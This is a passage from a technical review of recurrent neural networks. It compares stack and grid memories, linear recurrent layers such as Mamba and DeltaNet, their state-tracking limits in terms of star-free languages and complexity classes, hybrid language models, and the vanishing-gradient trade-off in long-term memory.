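He and Wu prove that some training length is enough for a controller of a given size that acts only on such a fixed set of situations. If the controller is correct on every input up to that length, it is correct on all longer inputs within the memory's range. The required length grows with the number of controller states, because a controller can use spare states to count steps and change its behaviour after a certain number.

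In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) built an 11-state controller that can add binary numbers of any length on an unlimited grid. They also built a 14-state controller that takes the same actions on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Training data within those lengths therefore cannot distinguish the two. When the researchers trained networks large enough to contain the faulty controller, five out of six configurations still generalised as far as they were tested. Gradient descent seems to favour the general rule here, though Papazov and colleagues do not explain why.

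A network with a separate memory does not always generalise to longer sequences. In the study by Delétang and colleagues, Stack-RNNs trained to reverse strings of fewer than ten symbols failed on longer ones, apparently because they had memorised the answers. A network can also generalise in one respect but not in another. Graves and colleagues trained their network to copy a sequence up to ten times. It could repeat longer sequences and continue past ten repetitions, but it then lost count and marked each further repetition as the last. The network received the number of repetitions as a single numerical input, and it had not seen values above ten in training.

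### Networks that leave their memory unused

String reversal shows how little the presence of a memory guarantees. Merrill trained LSTMs on 800 random binary strings of about 10 symbols and tested them on strings of about 50. Some of the networks also had attention, which let them look back at all their earlier hidden states while producing the output. Merrill compared them with results from Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*. These are the best scores from ten training runs:

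| Network | Strings of about 10 symbols | Longer strings | Average length of longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Merrill) | 94.0% | 51.6% | 50 |
| LSTM with attention (Merrill) | 100% | 51.7% | 50 |
| LSTM (Hao and colleagues) | 92.5% | 73.3% | 20 |
| Simple controller with stack (Hao and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 20 |

Merrill describes all four tests as using strings of about 50 symbols, but Hao and colleagues report an average length of 20 for theirs, so the stack network's perfect score comes from an easier test. Delétang and colleagues show that a stack can work on far longer strings.

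The LSTM with attention had enough memory for the task because it stores more hidden states as the input gets longer. It reversed the short strings perfectly but did hardly better than guessing on the longer ones. What it had learned about retrieving the stored symbols worked only for the lengths it had seen.

A stack does not guarantee success either. The controller in the table is a single layer with no memory of its own, so it has to use the stack. Its median score on longer strings was 100%, but its worst score in ten runs was 49%. When Hao and colleagues gave the same stack to an LSTM controller, the median was 71%, compared with 69% for an LSTM without a stack. In the example they examined, the LSTM controller pushed and popped the same way throughout the string, which suggests that it stored the symbols in its hidden state.

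Other tasks gave similar results. When predicting closing brackets, the simple controller never popped anything and used the top of the stack as scratch space. On long strings, the LSTM scored 87% with a stack and 86% without one. Hao and colleagues point out that few training examples require full use of a stack. Like Lan and colleagues, they suspect that a search that improves a solution step by step will rarely arrive at a complete stack.

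Joulin and Mikolov saw something comparable when they applied the Stack-RNN to ordinary English text, with the controller's recurrent connections restored. The network used its 60 stacks to keep a fading record of which words had occurred recently, but not their order. It predicted words better than a simple recurrent network but slightly worse than an LSTM.

Delétang and colleagues also tried LSTMs as stack controllers. The best of these models did about as well as those with simple controllers, but average performance was worse. They suggest that an LSTM's own counters can keep reaching new values on long inputs, which makes its interaction with the stack unpredictable.

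### Small controllers with large memories

Some recent designs deliberately keep the controller small. Papazov and colleagues place theirs on an unlimited grid, where it sees one cell at a time, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. In the main version, the controller's state changes by a matrix that depends only on the symbol it sees:

$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}$$

This equation can reproduce a finite-state machine exactly if it has one entry for each of the machine's states and its matrices contain only 0s and 1s. The researchers trained it on recordings of a hand-designed expert. The recordings included the symbol read, the symbol written and the move at every step, but not the expert's internal state.

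Some controllers learned to add 5,000-digit binary numbers, the longest in the test, from 25 recordings of additions with at most three digits. For multiplication, 100 recordings with at most five digits were enough to reach 1,000 digits. Elman networks and GRUs also reached these lengths on the binary tasks. Successful decimal controllers added two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of 9s, completing about 50 million steps without an error. By comparison, Papazov and colleagues report that transformers with written intermediate steps and specially designed position codes had managed arithmetic at two to seven times the training length.

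Another controller learned to run programs. It trained on 75 recordings of five small Turing machines, whose descriptions were written on the grid, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then correctly simulated ten machines, five of which were not in its training data, on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

The recordings make the problem considerably easier because they specify what the controller should write and where it should move. The networks of Hao and colleagues had to learn this from inputs and correct outputs alone. The results with recordings therefore show that gradient descent can learn a reliable controller, but they provide little evidence about whether it would learn to use the grid in the same way without them.

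He and Wu build more of the solution into the memory. It consists of rings that turn together, and each combination of ring positions serves as an address. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions provide 2,310 addresses with only 28 units. The controller can turn the rings and retrieve what it stored the last time they were in their current positions, but it has no access to the address itself. A controller trained on strings of at most five symbols, then given larger rings, reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

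If a string is too long for the rings, the addresses repeat and the controller retrieves symbols from the wrong place. With $L$ addresses and $n$ random bits, the theory predicts an accuracy of

$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}$$

which is 75% for a string of 4,620 bits and 2,310 addresses. The networks failed along the predicted curve. Larger rings would correct the errors without any change to the controller, whereas an LSTM that has learned to reverse only short strings has no separate part that one could enlarge.

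Separating the controller from its external memory also lets us measure each one. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) measures a controller's memory as the number of bits needed to specify its state. By this measure, the 15-state expert that the program-running controller learned from has four bits of internal memory. Everything else, including the program it runs, is stored on the grid. This external storage still counts towards the total memory, since the information has only moved.

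Some networks with a separate memory remain finite-state machines in practice. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) argues that one example is StackTrans, a transformer that keeps a stack of hidden states. In theory its stack can grow without limit, but restrictions in the version that people run confine it to a fixed, finite set of configurations.

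## Are the linear recurrent layers in current language models finite-state machines or lookup memories?

Linear recurrent layers can be both, because the same update can store values under keys and rearrange the values already stored. Every linear layer discussed here can store information, but how well it tracks a changing state depends on one matrix in its update. Layers like Mamba can keep, fade or overwrite what they hold, but they cannot compute parity. DeltaNet layers can compute parity if their designers let one number in the update exceed 1. In several large language models this number cannot exceed 1, and so far this seems to do little harm to their performance on ordinary text.

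### Why newer layers have linear updates

During training the whole text is available at once, but an LSTM still has to process it one symbol at a time, since each state depends on the previous one through squashing functions and gates. A linear recurrent network avoids the wait. For a single unit, its update is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ may depend on the current input and on the layers below, but not on the layer's own state. Two steps therefore combine into one step of the same form:

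$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

For example, "halve and add 3" followed by "double and subtract 1" is the same as "add 5", whatever $h$ was. One processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, and they can then merge the results. This method, called a parallel scan, takes on the order of 20 rounds for a million symbols. The QRNN described earlier already had an update of this kind.

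A tanh between the steps rules this out, because two such steps cannot be combined into one. Some methods instead guess all the states at once and correct the guesses repeatedly. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider these methods impractical for large models because they need a lot of memory and an unpredictable number of corrections.

### The state as a lookup memory

In many newer layers the hidden state is a matrix $S$. At each step the layer computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ from the input and adds their product to the matrix. To read, it multiplies the matrix by a query $q$:

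$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

Suppose a program has two variables, with the key (1, 0) for `a` and (0, 1) for `b`, and each value is a single number. After `a = 7` and `b = 4`, the state is $S = (7, 4)$. Multiplying the state by the query (1, 0) returns 7, and multiplying it by (0, 1) returns 4, so associative recall takes one multiplication. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces such memories to Teuvo Kohonen's work in 1972.

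Adding causes trouble when a value changes. After `a = 9`, the state becomes (16, 4), and the query for `a` returns 16. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced the addition with a delta rule, which first reads the value stored under the key and then writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

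With $\beta = 1$, the layer reads 7, adds 2 and reaches the correct state (9, 4). With $\beta = 0.5$, it moves only halfway, to (8, 4). The network computes $\beta$ from the input, so it can learn when to overwrite. DeltaNet is named after this rule, and Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that shrinks the whole matrix at each step.

Any vector can serve as a key to the memory, but keys interfere unless they are perpendicular. For example, the query (0.6, 0.8) would return a mixture of `a` and `b`. A matrix with $d$ columns has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular keys. In Olmo Hybrid, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 30 matrices of 192 × 96 numbers, so each matrix has room for at most 96 perpendicular keys. The layer stores about 550,000 numbers in total, or roughly 9 million bits at 16 bits per number, so it is a finite-state machine only in the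 sense that any computer with finite memory is.

### The same state as a machine

The delta rule can also be written as

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\underbrace{(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)}_{A_t} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The last term adds new information to the state. The transition matrix $A_t$ acts on everything already stored, much as an input symbol acts on the state of a finite-state machine.

Take the state (7, 4) again and let the next line of the program be `a, b = b, a`. The line contains no new values to write, so the layer has to rearrange its memory. With the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and nothing to write, two choices of $\beta$ give

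$$\beta = 2:\;\; A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\;\; (7, 4) \to (4, 7) \qquad\quad \beta = 1:\;\; A = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\;\; (7, 4) \to (5.5, 5.5)$$

The first choice swaps the variables. The second replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. Tracking the program's state here means moving stored items between addresses, as in the activity slots described earlier, so the layer can be called both a finite-state machine and a memory.

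A linear recurrence can track parity with a single number. The state $h$ starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 at each 1 and by 1 at each 0. On the string 1011, the state goes to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final minus sign means "odd". *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) describes this solution, though it prints a factor of 0 for the symbol 0, which has to be 1 because 0 would erase the state. The paper also points out that none of the layers it surveyed could use this solution, because in every layer whose factor depended on the input, the formula for that factor ruled out negative values.

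### What layers like Mamba can track

Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate non-negative factor. Its transition matrix is therefore diagonal, so no entry can affect another within the layer.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that such a network cannot compute parity for strings of every length, however many layers it has. Their proof considers a string of all 1s. The first layer then multiplies its state by the same factor $a$ and adds the same amount $b$ at every step. The state settles at a fixed value if $a$ is below 1, grows steadily if $a$ is 1, and grows ever faster if $a$ is above 1, so it never alternates. The layer rescales the state to a standard size before passing it on, so its output settles even if the state grows. The next layer therefore receives a nearly constant input, and the same argument applies to it.

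The growing state contains a count that determines the parity, but the rest of the network can't easily compute whether a very large number is even, especially after rescaling. The proof assumes the same precision as Weiss and colleagues' work on LSTMs, in which whole numbers can grow but fractions have a fixed number of digits.

Non-negative factors are enough for a different kind of state. In the flip-flop language, a string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w means "write the next bit", i means "ignore it", and r means "the next bit must equal the last one written". In w1 i0 r, for example, the next bit must be 1. Two layers can handle this:

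1. The first layer remembers the latest instruction, so that the second knows which instruction each bit belongs to.
2. The second layer uses a factor of 0 to replace its stored bit after w, and a factor of 1 to keep it after i or r.

The flip-flop is both a finite-state machine and a memory with a single slot. Sarrof and colleagues showed that everything these layers can do with a bounded state is built from flip-flops. They used Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's theorem about breaking finite-state machines into simple parts to prove that networks with non-negative factors can handle a regular language if and only if it is star-free.

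A language is star-free if one can define it from individual symbols using concatenation, "and", "or" and "not", without the star operator, which means "repeat any number of times". For example, the language consisting of 01, 0101, 010101 and so on is star-free, because these are exactly the binary strings that begin with 0, end with 1, and contain neither 00 nor 11. Parity is not star-free, because recognising it requires counting modulo 2. In general, a regular language fails to be star-free exactly when recognising it requires counting modulo some number.

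Nested brackets with a depth limit form a star-free language, and two Mamba-type layers can match them without a stack. The first layer counts the depth. The second stores the most recent opening bracket at each depth, overwriting the previous one, so nothing needs to be popped. The number of units needed grows in the same way as in Hewitt's stack construction.

To test the theory, Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested it on strings of up to 100. A string counted as correct only if Mamba predicted the possible next symbols correctly at every position.

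| Languages | Number | Mamba's results |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 11 | Learned all of them, including on longer strings |
| Regular but not star-free | 7 | Did poorly on all of them |
| Requiring counters | 9 | Learned them, but was less accurate on longer strings |

LSTMs had handled all 27 perfectly in an earlier study. The split between the first two rows matches the theorem exactly. Training results rarely agree this well with a theorem about which weights are possible. Mamba's weaker results with counters also make sense, since the count reaches values that never occurred in training. On the flip-flop language, a small Mamba network reached zero error after about 1,400 training steps. An LSTM needed 500, while transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000.

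### Letting DeltaNet's factor turn negative

DeltaNet's transition matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$ leaves every direction perpendicular to the key unchanged and multiplies the component along the key by $1 - \beta$. In the original design, $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so this factor cannot be negative. If $\beta$ can go up to 2, the factor can reach −1, which gives the layer the sign flip it needs for parity and the swap shown above. This change only requires doubling the output of the function that computes $\beta$.

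Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proposed this extension in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) summarises their theory. With finite precision, a linear recurrent network whose eigenvalues are all positive cannot compute parity. Counting modulo 3 requires non-triangular transition matrices. Products of DeltaNet-type matrices can implement any regular language.

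Matrix products matter because one DeltaNet step can make at most one swap, and moving three objects around in a circle takes two swaps. A later design, DeltaProduct, therefore applies several such matrices per symbol. An ordinary DeltaNet can also divide the computation among several layers.

Despite the limit on $\beta$, Steifer gives a construction in which a layer with $\beta$ no higher than 1 computes parity if each bit appears as two tokens. In exact arithmetic, the product of two such transition matrices still has no negative eigenvalue, so the construction presumably relies on rounding. That would fit Nowak and colleagues' warning that such theorems depend on how the arithmetic rounds.

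### What parallel training rules out

A linear layer with a negative factor is still less powerful than a nonlinear one. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. The important resource here is depth, the number of steps a computation takes when everything that can run in parallel does.

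| Network | Examples | Class | A problem among the hardest in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | S4, Mamba | Within TC⁰ | |
| Permutation-diagonal linear | PD-SSM | NC¹ | Following an arbitrary finite-state machine |
| DeltaNet-type linear | DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC¹ | The sign of an entry in a long product of 3 × 3 matrices |
| Nonlinear, with $O(\log n)$ bits | Networks with a ReLU update | L | Following a path through a sorted graph |
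| Nonlinear, with polynomially many bits | The same | P | Any problem solvable in polynomial time can be reduced to it |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC⁰ covers problems solvable in a constant number of steps with gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. It also contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass. NC¹ allows a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, and its gates have only two inputs. PNC¹ is similar, but its circuits add and multiply numbers and then check whether the result is positive. L contains the problems a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time.

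A diagonal layer cannot simulate every finite-state machine. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the result of swapping objects can depend on the order of the swaps. Stacking layers solves this for some machines, but not for those that track swaps among five objects. A permutation-diagonal layer's matrix has at most one non-zero entry in each column, so the layer can send each state to exactly one next state, as a transition table does.

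DeltaNet-type layers go further, since four of them can imitate any weighted finite-state machine. They can therefore convert a binary string to its numerical value, which, as explained earlier, an LSTM cannot do for strings of every length. On the other hand, they probably can't solve the path problem. In that problem, the network reads a starting node, a list of edges sorted by where they begin, and a target node. Each node has at most one edge leading out of it. Suppose that the start is 1, the edges are 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5, and the target is 5. A nonlinear network only has to remember its current node:

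| Edge read | Current node before | Current node after |
|---|---|---|
| 1→3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2→4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3→5 | 3 | 5 |

At every edge it compares the edge's starting node with its state, and the result determines whether it moves. A linear layer cannot do this, because its coefficients do not depend on its state. It could instead use a separate entry of the state for each node and let every edge move the contents of one entry to another, but a fixed-size state has too few entries for large graphs.

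Linearity makes recurrent networks faster. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that every linear recurrent network can process $n$ tokens at a depth close to $\log n$. Nonlinear networks with $O(\log n)$ bits probably need a depth of $(\log n)^2$. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, $\log n$ is between 16 and 20, while $(\log n)^2$ is between 256 and 400.

### Which limits are proved

The word "probably" is necessary because mathematicians have not shown that these classes differ. Four of the comparisons depend on unproved conjectures:

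- Diagonal layers with $O(\log n)$ bits cannot follow every finite-state machine if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.
- Permutation-diagonal layers cannot do everything that DeltaNet-type layers can if NC¹ and PNC¹ differ.
- Linear layers cannot solve the path problem if some problems in L need circuits noticeably deeper than $\log n$.
- Nonlinear networks with polynomially many bits cannot run in a depth of any fixed power of $\log n$ if P contains problems that resist parallel computation, in other words if P differs from the class NC.

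All four were open when Merrill, Jiang and colleagues published their paper in 2026. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, for example, the first argument would fail, but that would not prove that Mamba can track the states.

The results for bounded states are unconditional, including Sarrof and colleagues' theorem about star-free languages and a theorem by Santoni (2026). *Yggdrasil*, Santoni's paper, proves that no stack of diagonal layers can track the even permutations of five objects if each layer can reach only finitely many states. This holds even if the factors can be negative and each layer's factors can depend on all the layers below. These results are arguably more relevant to a network on a real computer, which has a fixed number of bits.

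Merrill, Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on the two harder problems at sizes up to 100 and tested them at sizes up to 300. On the path problem, every network did well at the training sizes, but only the nonlinear one stayed nearly perfect on larger graphs. On products of 3 × 3 matrices, the nonlinear network, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did well, including on longer products, while the transformer and Mamba did much worse. This ranking agrees with the theory, but the theory doesn't predict failure at any particular size. A large linear layer could have one entry for each node in a graph of 300 nodes, so the failures on the path problem are better evidence of what the networks learned than of what they could represent.

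### State tracking in trained networks

Other experiments also show a gap between what a layer can represent and what it learns. Santoni trained nine kinds of network on five tasks with sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for seven of the networks, each from whichever of three runs did best on separate validation data.

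| Network | All permutations of five objects | Even permutations only | Parity | Position on a ring | Arithmetic modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| GRU | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 | 51 | 24 | 23 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 | 2 | 57 | 65 | 40 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 83 |
| DeltaProduct, four factors | 94 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
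| PD-SSM | 1 | 2 | 81 | 99 | 98 |
| Yggdrasil | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | at least 90 |

PD-SSM, the permutation-diagonal network, can in theory follow any finite-state machine, but it did no better than guessing on permutations of five objects. The GRU and LSTM solved everything, but both have to train one step at a time.

Santoni's own design, Yggdrasil, stores a large bank of transition matrices and looks one up at each step, using the current symbol and the state of the layer below as the address. In effect, a lookup memory holds the transition table of a state machine. Because the choice of matrix doesn't depend on the layer's own state, training can still use the parallel scan.

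Some simple tasks require the state of the layer below. To remember the first symbol of a string, for example, a network must store a 0 that comes first but ignore a 0 that comes later, so a rule that depends only on the current symbol is not enough. Santoni proved that a single layer with such a rule cannot do this if it has finitely many states and its transitions never enlarge a vector. Adding a second layer solves the problem, because it can tell from the layer below whether the string has just begun. When Santoni removed this context from Yggdrasil, its accuracy on modular arithmetic fell to chance.

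Mishra and colleagues tested models on permutations of only three objects, training on sequences of 128 symbols and testing on up to 512. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues did not learn the task at all. DeltaProduct with two factors was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then got worse. The GRU and M²RNN both stayed at 99.5% or higher throughout. M²RNN is a new nonlinear layer that stores its state as a matrix, like DeltaNet, but passes the update through tanh.

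Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) got better results from DeltaNet with a more realistic task in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They turned permutations of five objects into recordings of Python sessions, in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of them. The networks had 280 million parameters and learned by predicting the next token, as language models do. DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 learned to track the variables and kept tracking them in longer sessions. DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 1 did not, and neither did a transformer.

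The researchers then looked for the mechanism in DeltaNet's layers, which each contain several heads with their own matrices. One head in layer 12 consistently set $\beta$ to 2, and its keys used far fewer directions than those of any other head. When the researchers scaled down $\beta$ in that head so that its factor could no longer turn negative, accuracy dropped sharply. Doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. This is direct evidence that training produced the sign flip the theory requires and that the state-tracking machine is in a single head.

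Real programs are harder, because the code may not show which command ran. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability 1/2 and then prints one of them, revealing that no swap took place. An observer's belief goes from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) and back to (1, 0). The last step requires dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. A linear layer can set the second entry to 0 but can't do this division, so it is left with (1/2, 0). After 20 rounds, the remaining entry is about one millionth. The proportions are still correct, but the numbers eventually become too small to distinguish from rounding errors or the effects of new input. Siems and colleagues prove that this happens when a linear layer represents beliefs in the natural way. A nonlinear network can restore the scale at each step.

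### What hybrid language models gain

Most large models with linear recurrent layers are hybrids that also include some attention layers. Attention keeps a record of all earlier tokens and can look up any of them, which makes up for the recurrent layers' limited storage. The recurrent layers, in turn, can track a state.

Some tasks require both a finite-state machine and a lookup memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a program that defines a long list of bits and five variables, swaps the variables many times, and ends by looking up `bits[a]`. A recurrent layer can work out the value of `a`, and attention can then fetch the right bit. The paper proves that neither kind of layer can do the whole task alone, although the proof for attention assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

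Steifer proves a similar result without relying on a conjecture, for networks with constant precision. The network reads $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must output bit $j$, flipped if the number of 1s is odd. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer immediately. Attention alone must first write out intermediate tokens, and the number required grows as a power of the input length. Gated DeltaNet alone needs at least $n - 1$ bits of state, because two different strings can give the same answers for every $j$ only if one is the other with every bit flipped.

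Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained small networks on such tasks. Removing negative eigenvalues made the networks much worse at state tracking. With 128 updates, the purely recurrent network's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 22%, where guessing gives 20%, and the hybrid's fell to 36%. On the combined task, the hybrid's accuracy fell from almost perfect to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Allowing negative eigenvalues made little difference when the task was simply to look up a bit.

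Their main model, Olmo Hybrid, has 7 billion parameters and three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It closely matches Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. It reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. After the second stage of training, it scored higher than Olmo 3 in every main category of their benchmark.

Merrill, Li and colleagues' comparisons of smaller models don't fit well with the idea that state tracking explains this, although they offer a theory in which an architecture that can express more tasks learns from less data. The figures below are for models with roughly a billion parameters and show the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the correct answers, so lower is better.

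| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, positive eigenvalues only | 0.667 |

The version that cannot swap two variables in one step did as well as the one that can. At most other sizes, the two differed by about 0.01 or less, and each was sometimes ahead. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, but add that Gated DeltaNet might have other advantages over transformers even with positive eigenvalues. The language models Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all use Gated DeltaNet or a close variant, without negative eigenvalues.

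The results for M²RNN are more favourable to state tracking. Mishra and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token, and measured perplexity (lower is better). On Wikipedia text, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 13.51. Replacing one of its recurrent layers with M²RNN lowered this to 13.07 and made training at most 6% slower. They attribute the gain to the nonlinear update. But a hybrid with Mamba-2, which is worse at state tracking than Gated DeltaNet, scored 13.10 without any nonlinear recurrent layer.

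Memory size seems to matter more. Without attention, a GRU scored 14.80, although it tracks permutations almost perfectly. M²RNN, which has a much larger state, scored 13.80, close to Mamba-2 at 13.73 and Gated DeltaNet at 13.89. Santoni's much smaller models, which predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time, also suggest this. Making all the entries in each of Yggdrasil's banks share one transition matrix ruined its modular arithmetic but changed its loss on text by at most 0.003 bits per byte. Removing the recurrence from those layers altogether raised the loss by 0.244 bits per byte.

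## How does the mechanism affect dependencies over long distances?

A long-distance dependency can require a network to hold a little information for a long time, or to hold a lot of information at once. In "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing", the verb depends on a single bit, whether the subject is plural, however many words come between them. Repeating a list of 50 phone numbers requires storing every digit, even if there is no delay. Two well-separated states are enough to hold one bit, but gradient descent may struggle to learn when to store it. A long enough list exceeds the limit set by the size of the hidden state, which training cannot raise.

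*On the Memory Properties of Recurrent Neural Models* (Russell, Benetos and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) introduces tasks that separate these demands. In one task, the network must output the symbol it read a fixed number of steps ago, so it must store every symbol in between. In another, it must keep a single value and replace it only when a trigger symbol appears. LSTMs and GRUs were less reliable than simple recurrent networks at the fixed delay but better at the task with a trigger. That makes sense because a fixed delay needs a shift register, which moves every stored symbol at each step, while a gate can hold one value in place until the trigger appears.

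### Stable states and vanishing gradients

One unit is enough to hold a bit indefinitely. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a unit that feeds back into itself with weight $w$ and receives an input $u_t$:

$$a_t = w\tanh(a_{t-1}) + u_t$$

If $w$ is above 1, the unit has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, and its sign stores the bit. With $w = 2$, the resting values are about 1.9 and −1.9. An input of −0.5 lowers the positive value but never pushes it below zero, even when repeated at every step.

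The trouble comes in training. To learn from an error at step 100 what the network should have stored at step 1, gradient descent has to calculate how a small change in the state at step 1 would affect the state at step 100. By the chain rule, this is a product with one factor for every step:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_\tau} = \prod_{i=\tau+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

For the single unit, each factor is $w(1 - \tanh^2 a)$. At a stable resting value the factor has to be below 1, since otherwise small disturbances would grow instead of dying out. The product therefore shrinks exponentially, which is the vanishing gradient problem. (If the factors stay above 1, the gradient explodes instead.) The formula gives these values for a unit at rest:

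| Weight $w$ | Largest repeated input the bit survives | Factor per step | Gradient after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The better the unit resists noise, the faster the gradient vanishes. Bengio and colleagues proved that networks of any size face this trade-off if they store information in stable states of this kind. They point out that the trade-off also applies to a network that moves between stable states, as a finite-state machine does.

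The gradient for a weight adds up contributions from all earlier steps, so it doesn't vanish as a whole. Recent steps dominate the sum, so the network learns short dependencies while long ones have almost no effect. In Bengio and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training got worse as sequences got longer, even when the network only had to hold one bit. On parity, only two of their six methods worked: simulated annealing, a slow random search, and a method that sent discrete error signals through hard-threshold units.

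Yet van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks learned by gradient descent and still worked on sequences of 10,000 symbols. Their training strings had at most 10 symbols, so gradients had little chance to vanish, and the rule for short strings also works for long ones. Bengio and colleagues had also noted that starting with short sequences helps a lot if the task has a short version. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) examines mixtures of short and long dependencies. In one experiment, all sequences had 100 symbols, but in 40% of the training sequences the relevant symbols were close to the end. The networks did best on long dependencies when these symbols fell within a window of intermediate size, such as the last 10 symbols. A very small window contains few irrelevant symbols, so the network has little chance to learn to keep its state unchanged when it reads them. A large window makes the short dependencies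 longer and therefore harder to learn.

Vanishing gradients are therefore most damaging when a dependency never occurs at short range.

### When stable states help

Training doesn't always produce stable states for memories. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021) trained 1,524 networks to remember one pattern until a second one arrived. In 703 networks, each memory had its own stable fixed point. In another 534, the hidden state drifted slowly through a region that preserved the memory for a while, on its way to a fixed point unrelated to the memory. The rest used loops or a mixture of mechanisms.

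When the researchers made the delay five times longer, the networks with fixed points still worked. The drifting networks worked with delays up to twice the original length, but gradually lost the stored information beyond that. But when the researchers added noise to the first pattern, the networks with fixed points failed at modest noise levels, while the drifting ones performed well even with strong noise.

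This result is compatible with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that stable states resist noise, because the noise came at a different time. In the 1994 task, it came after the network had stored its bit, so the stable state protected the bit. Here, it came while the network was still reading the pattern, and it built up until the hidden state ended at the wrong fixed point, where stability preserved the mistake.

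### Why long memories are hard to train even with gates

An LSTM can avoid the conflict. If its forget gate is at 1 and its input gate is at 0, the cell keeps its value exactly, and the gradient along the cell is multiplied by 1 at each step. The closed input gate keeps out noise that a stable state would otherwise have to correct. Mamba-type layers hold the bit in the flip-flop task in the same way. In practice, the forget gate is slightly below 1. At 0.99, 37% of the value is left after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

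That advantage does not always show up in results. Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017), in *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, compared LSTMs with simple recurrent networks on six regular languages. Three languages forbade certain runs of adjacent symbols, and three forbade certain symbols from appearing in a certain order, however far apart. A rule of the second type might be "no b anywhere after an a", which takes one bit of memory to enforce. LSTMs generally did worse on the long-distance languages than on the local ones, and simple recurrent networks did better than LSTMs on the most complex long-distance language. Avcu and colleagues also ran a classical algorithm that always finds the right finite-state machine if the data are sufficient. Its results suggested that nearly all the long-distance training sets were sufficient, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the failures.

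Part of the explanation may be that long memories make a network extremely sensitive to its own weights. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the phrase "curse of memory" for a related finding, that long memory in the target makes it very hard for linear networks both to approximate the target and to learn it. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, showed that training becomes difficult even if gradients don't explode. They considered the simplest linear unit:

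$$h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$$

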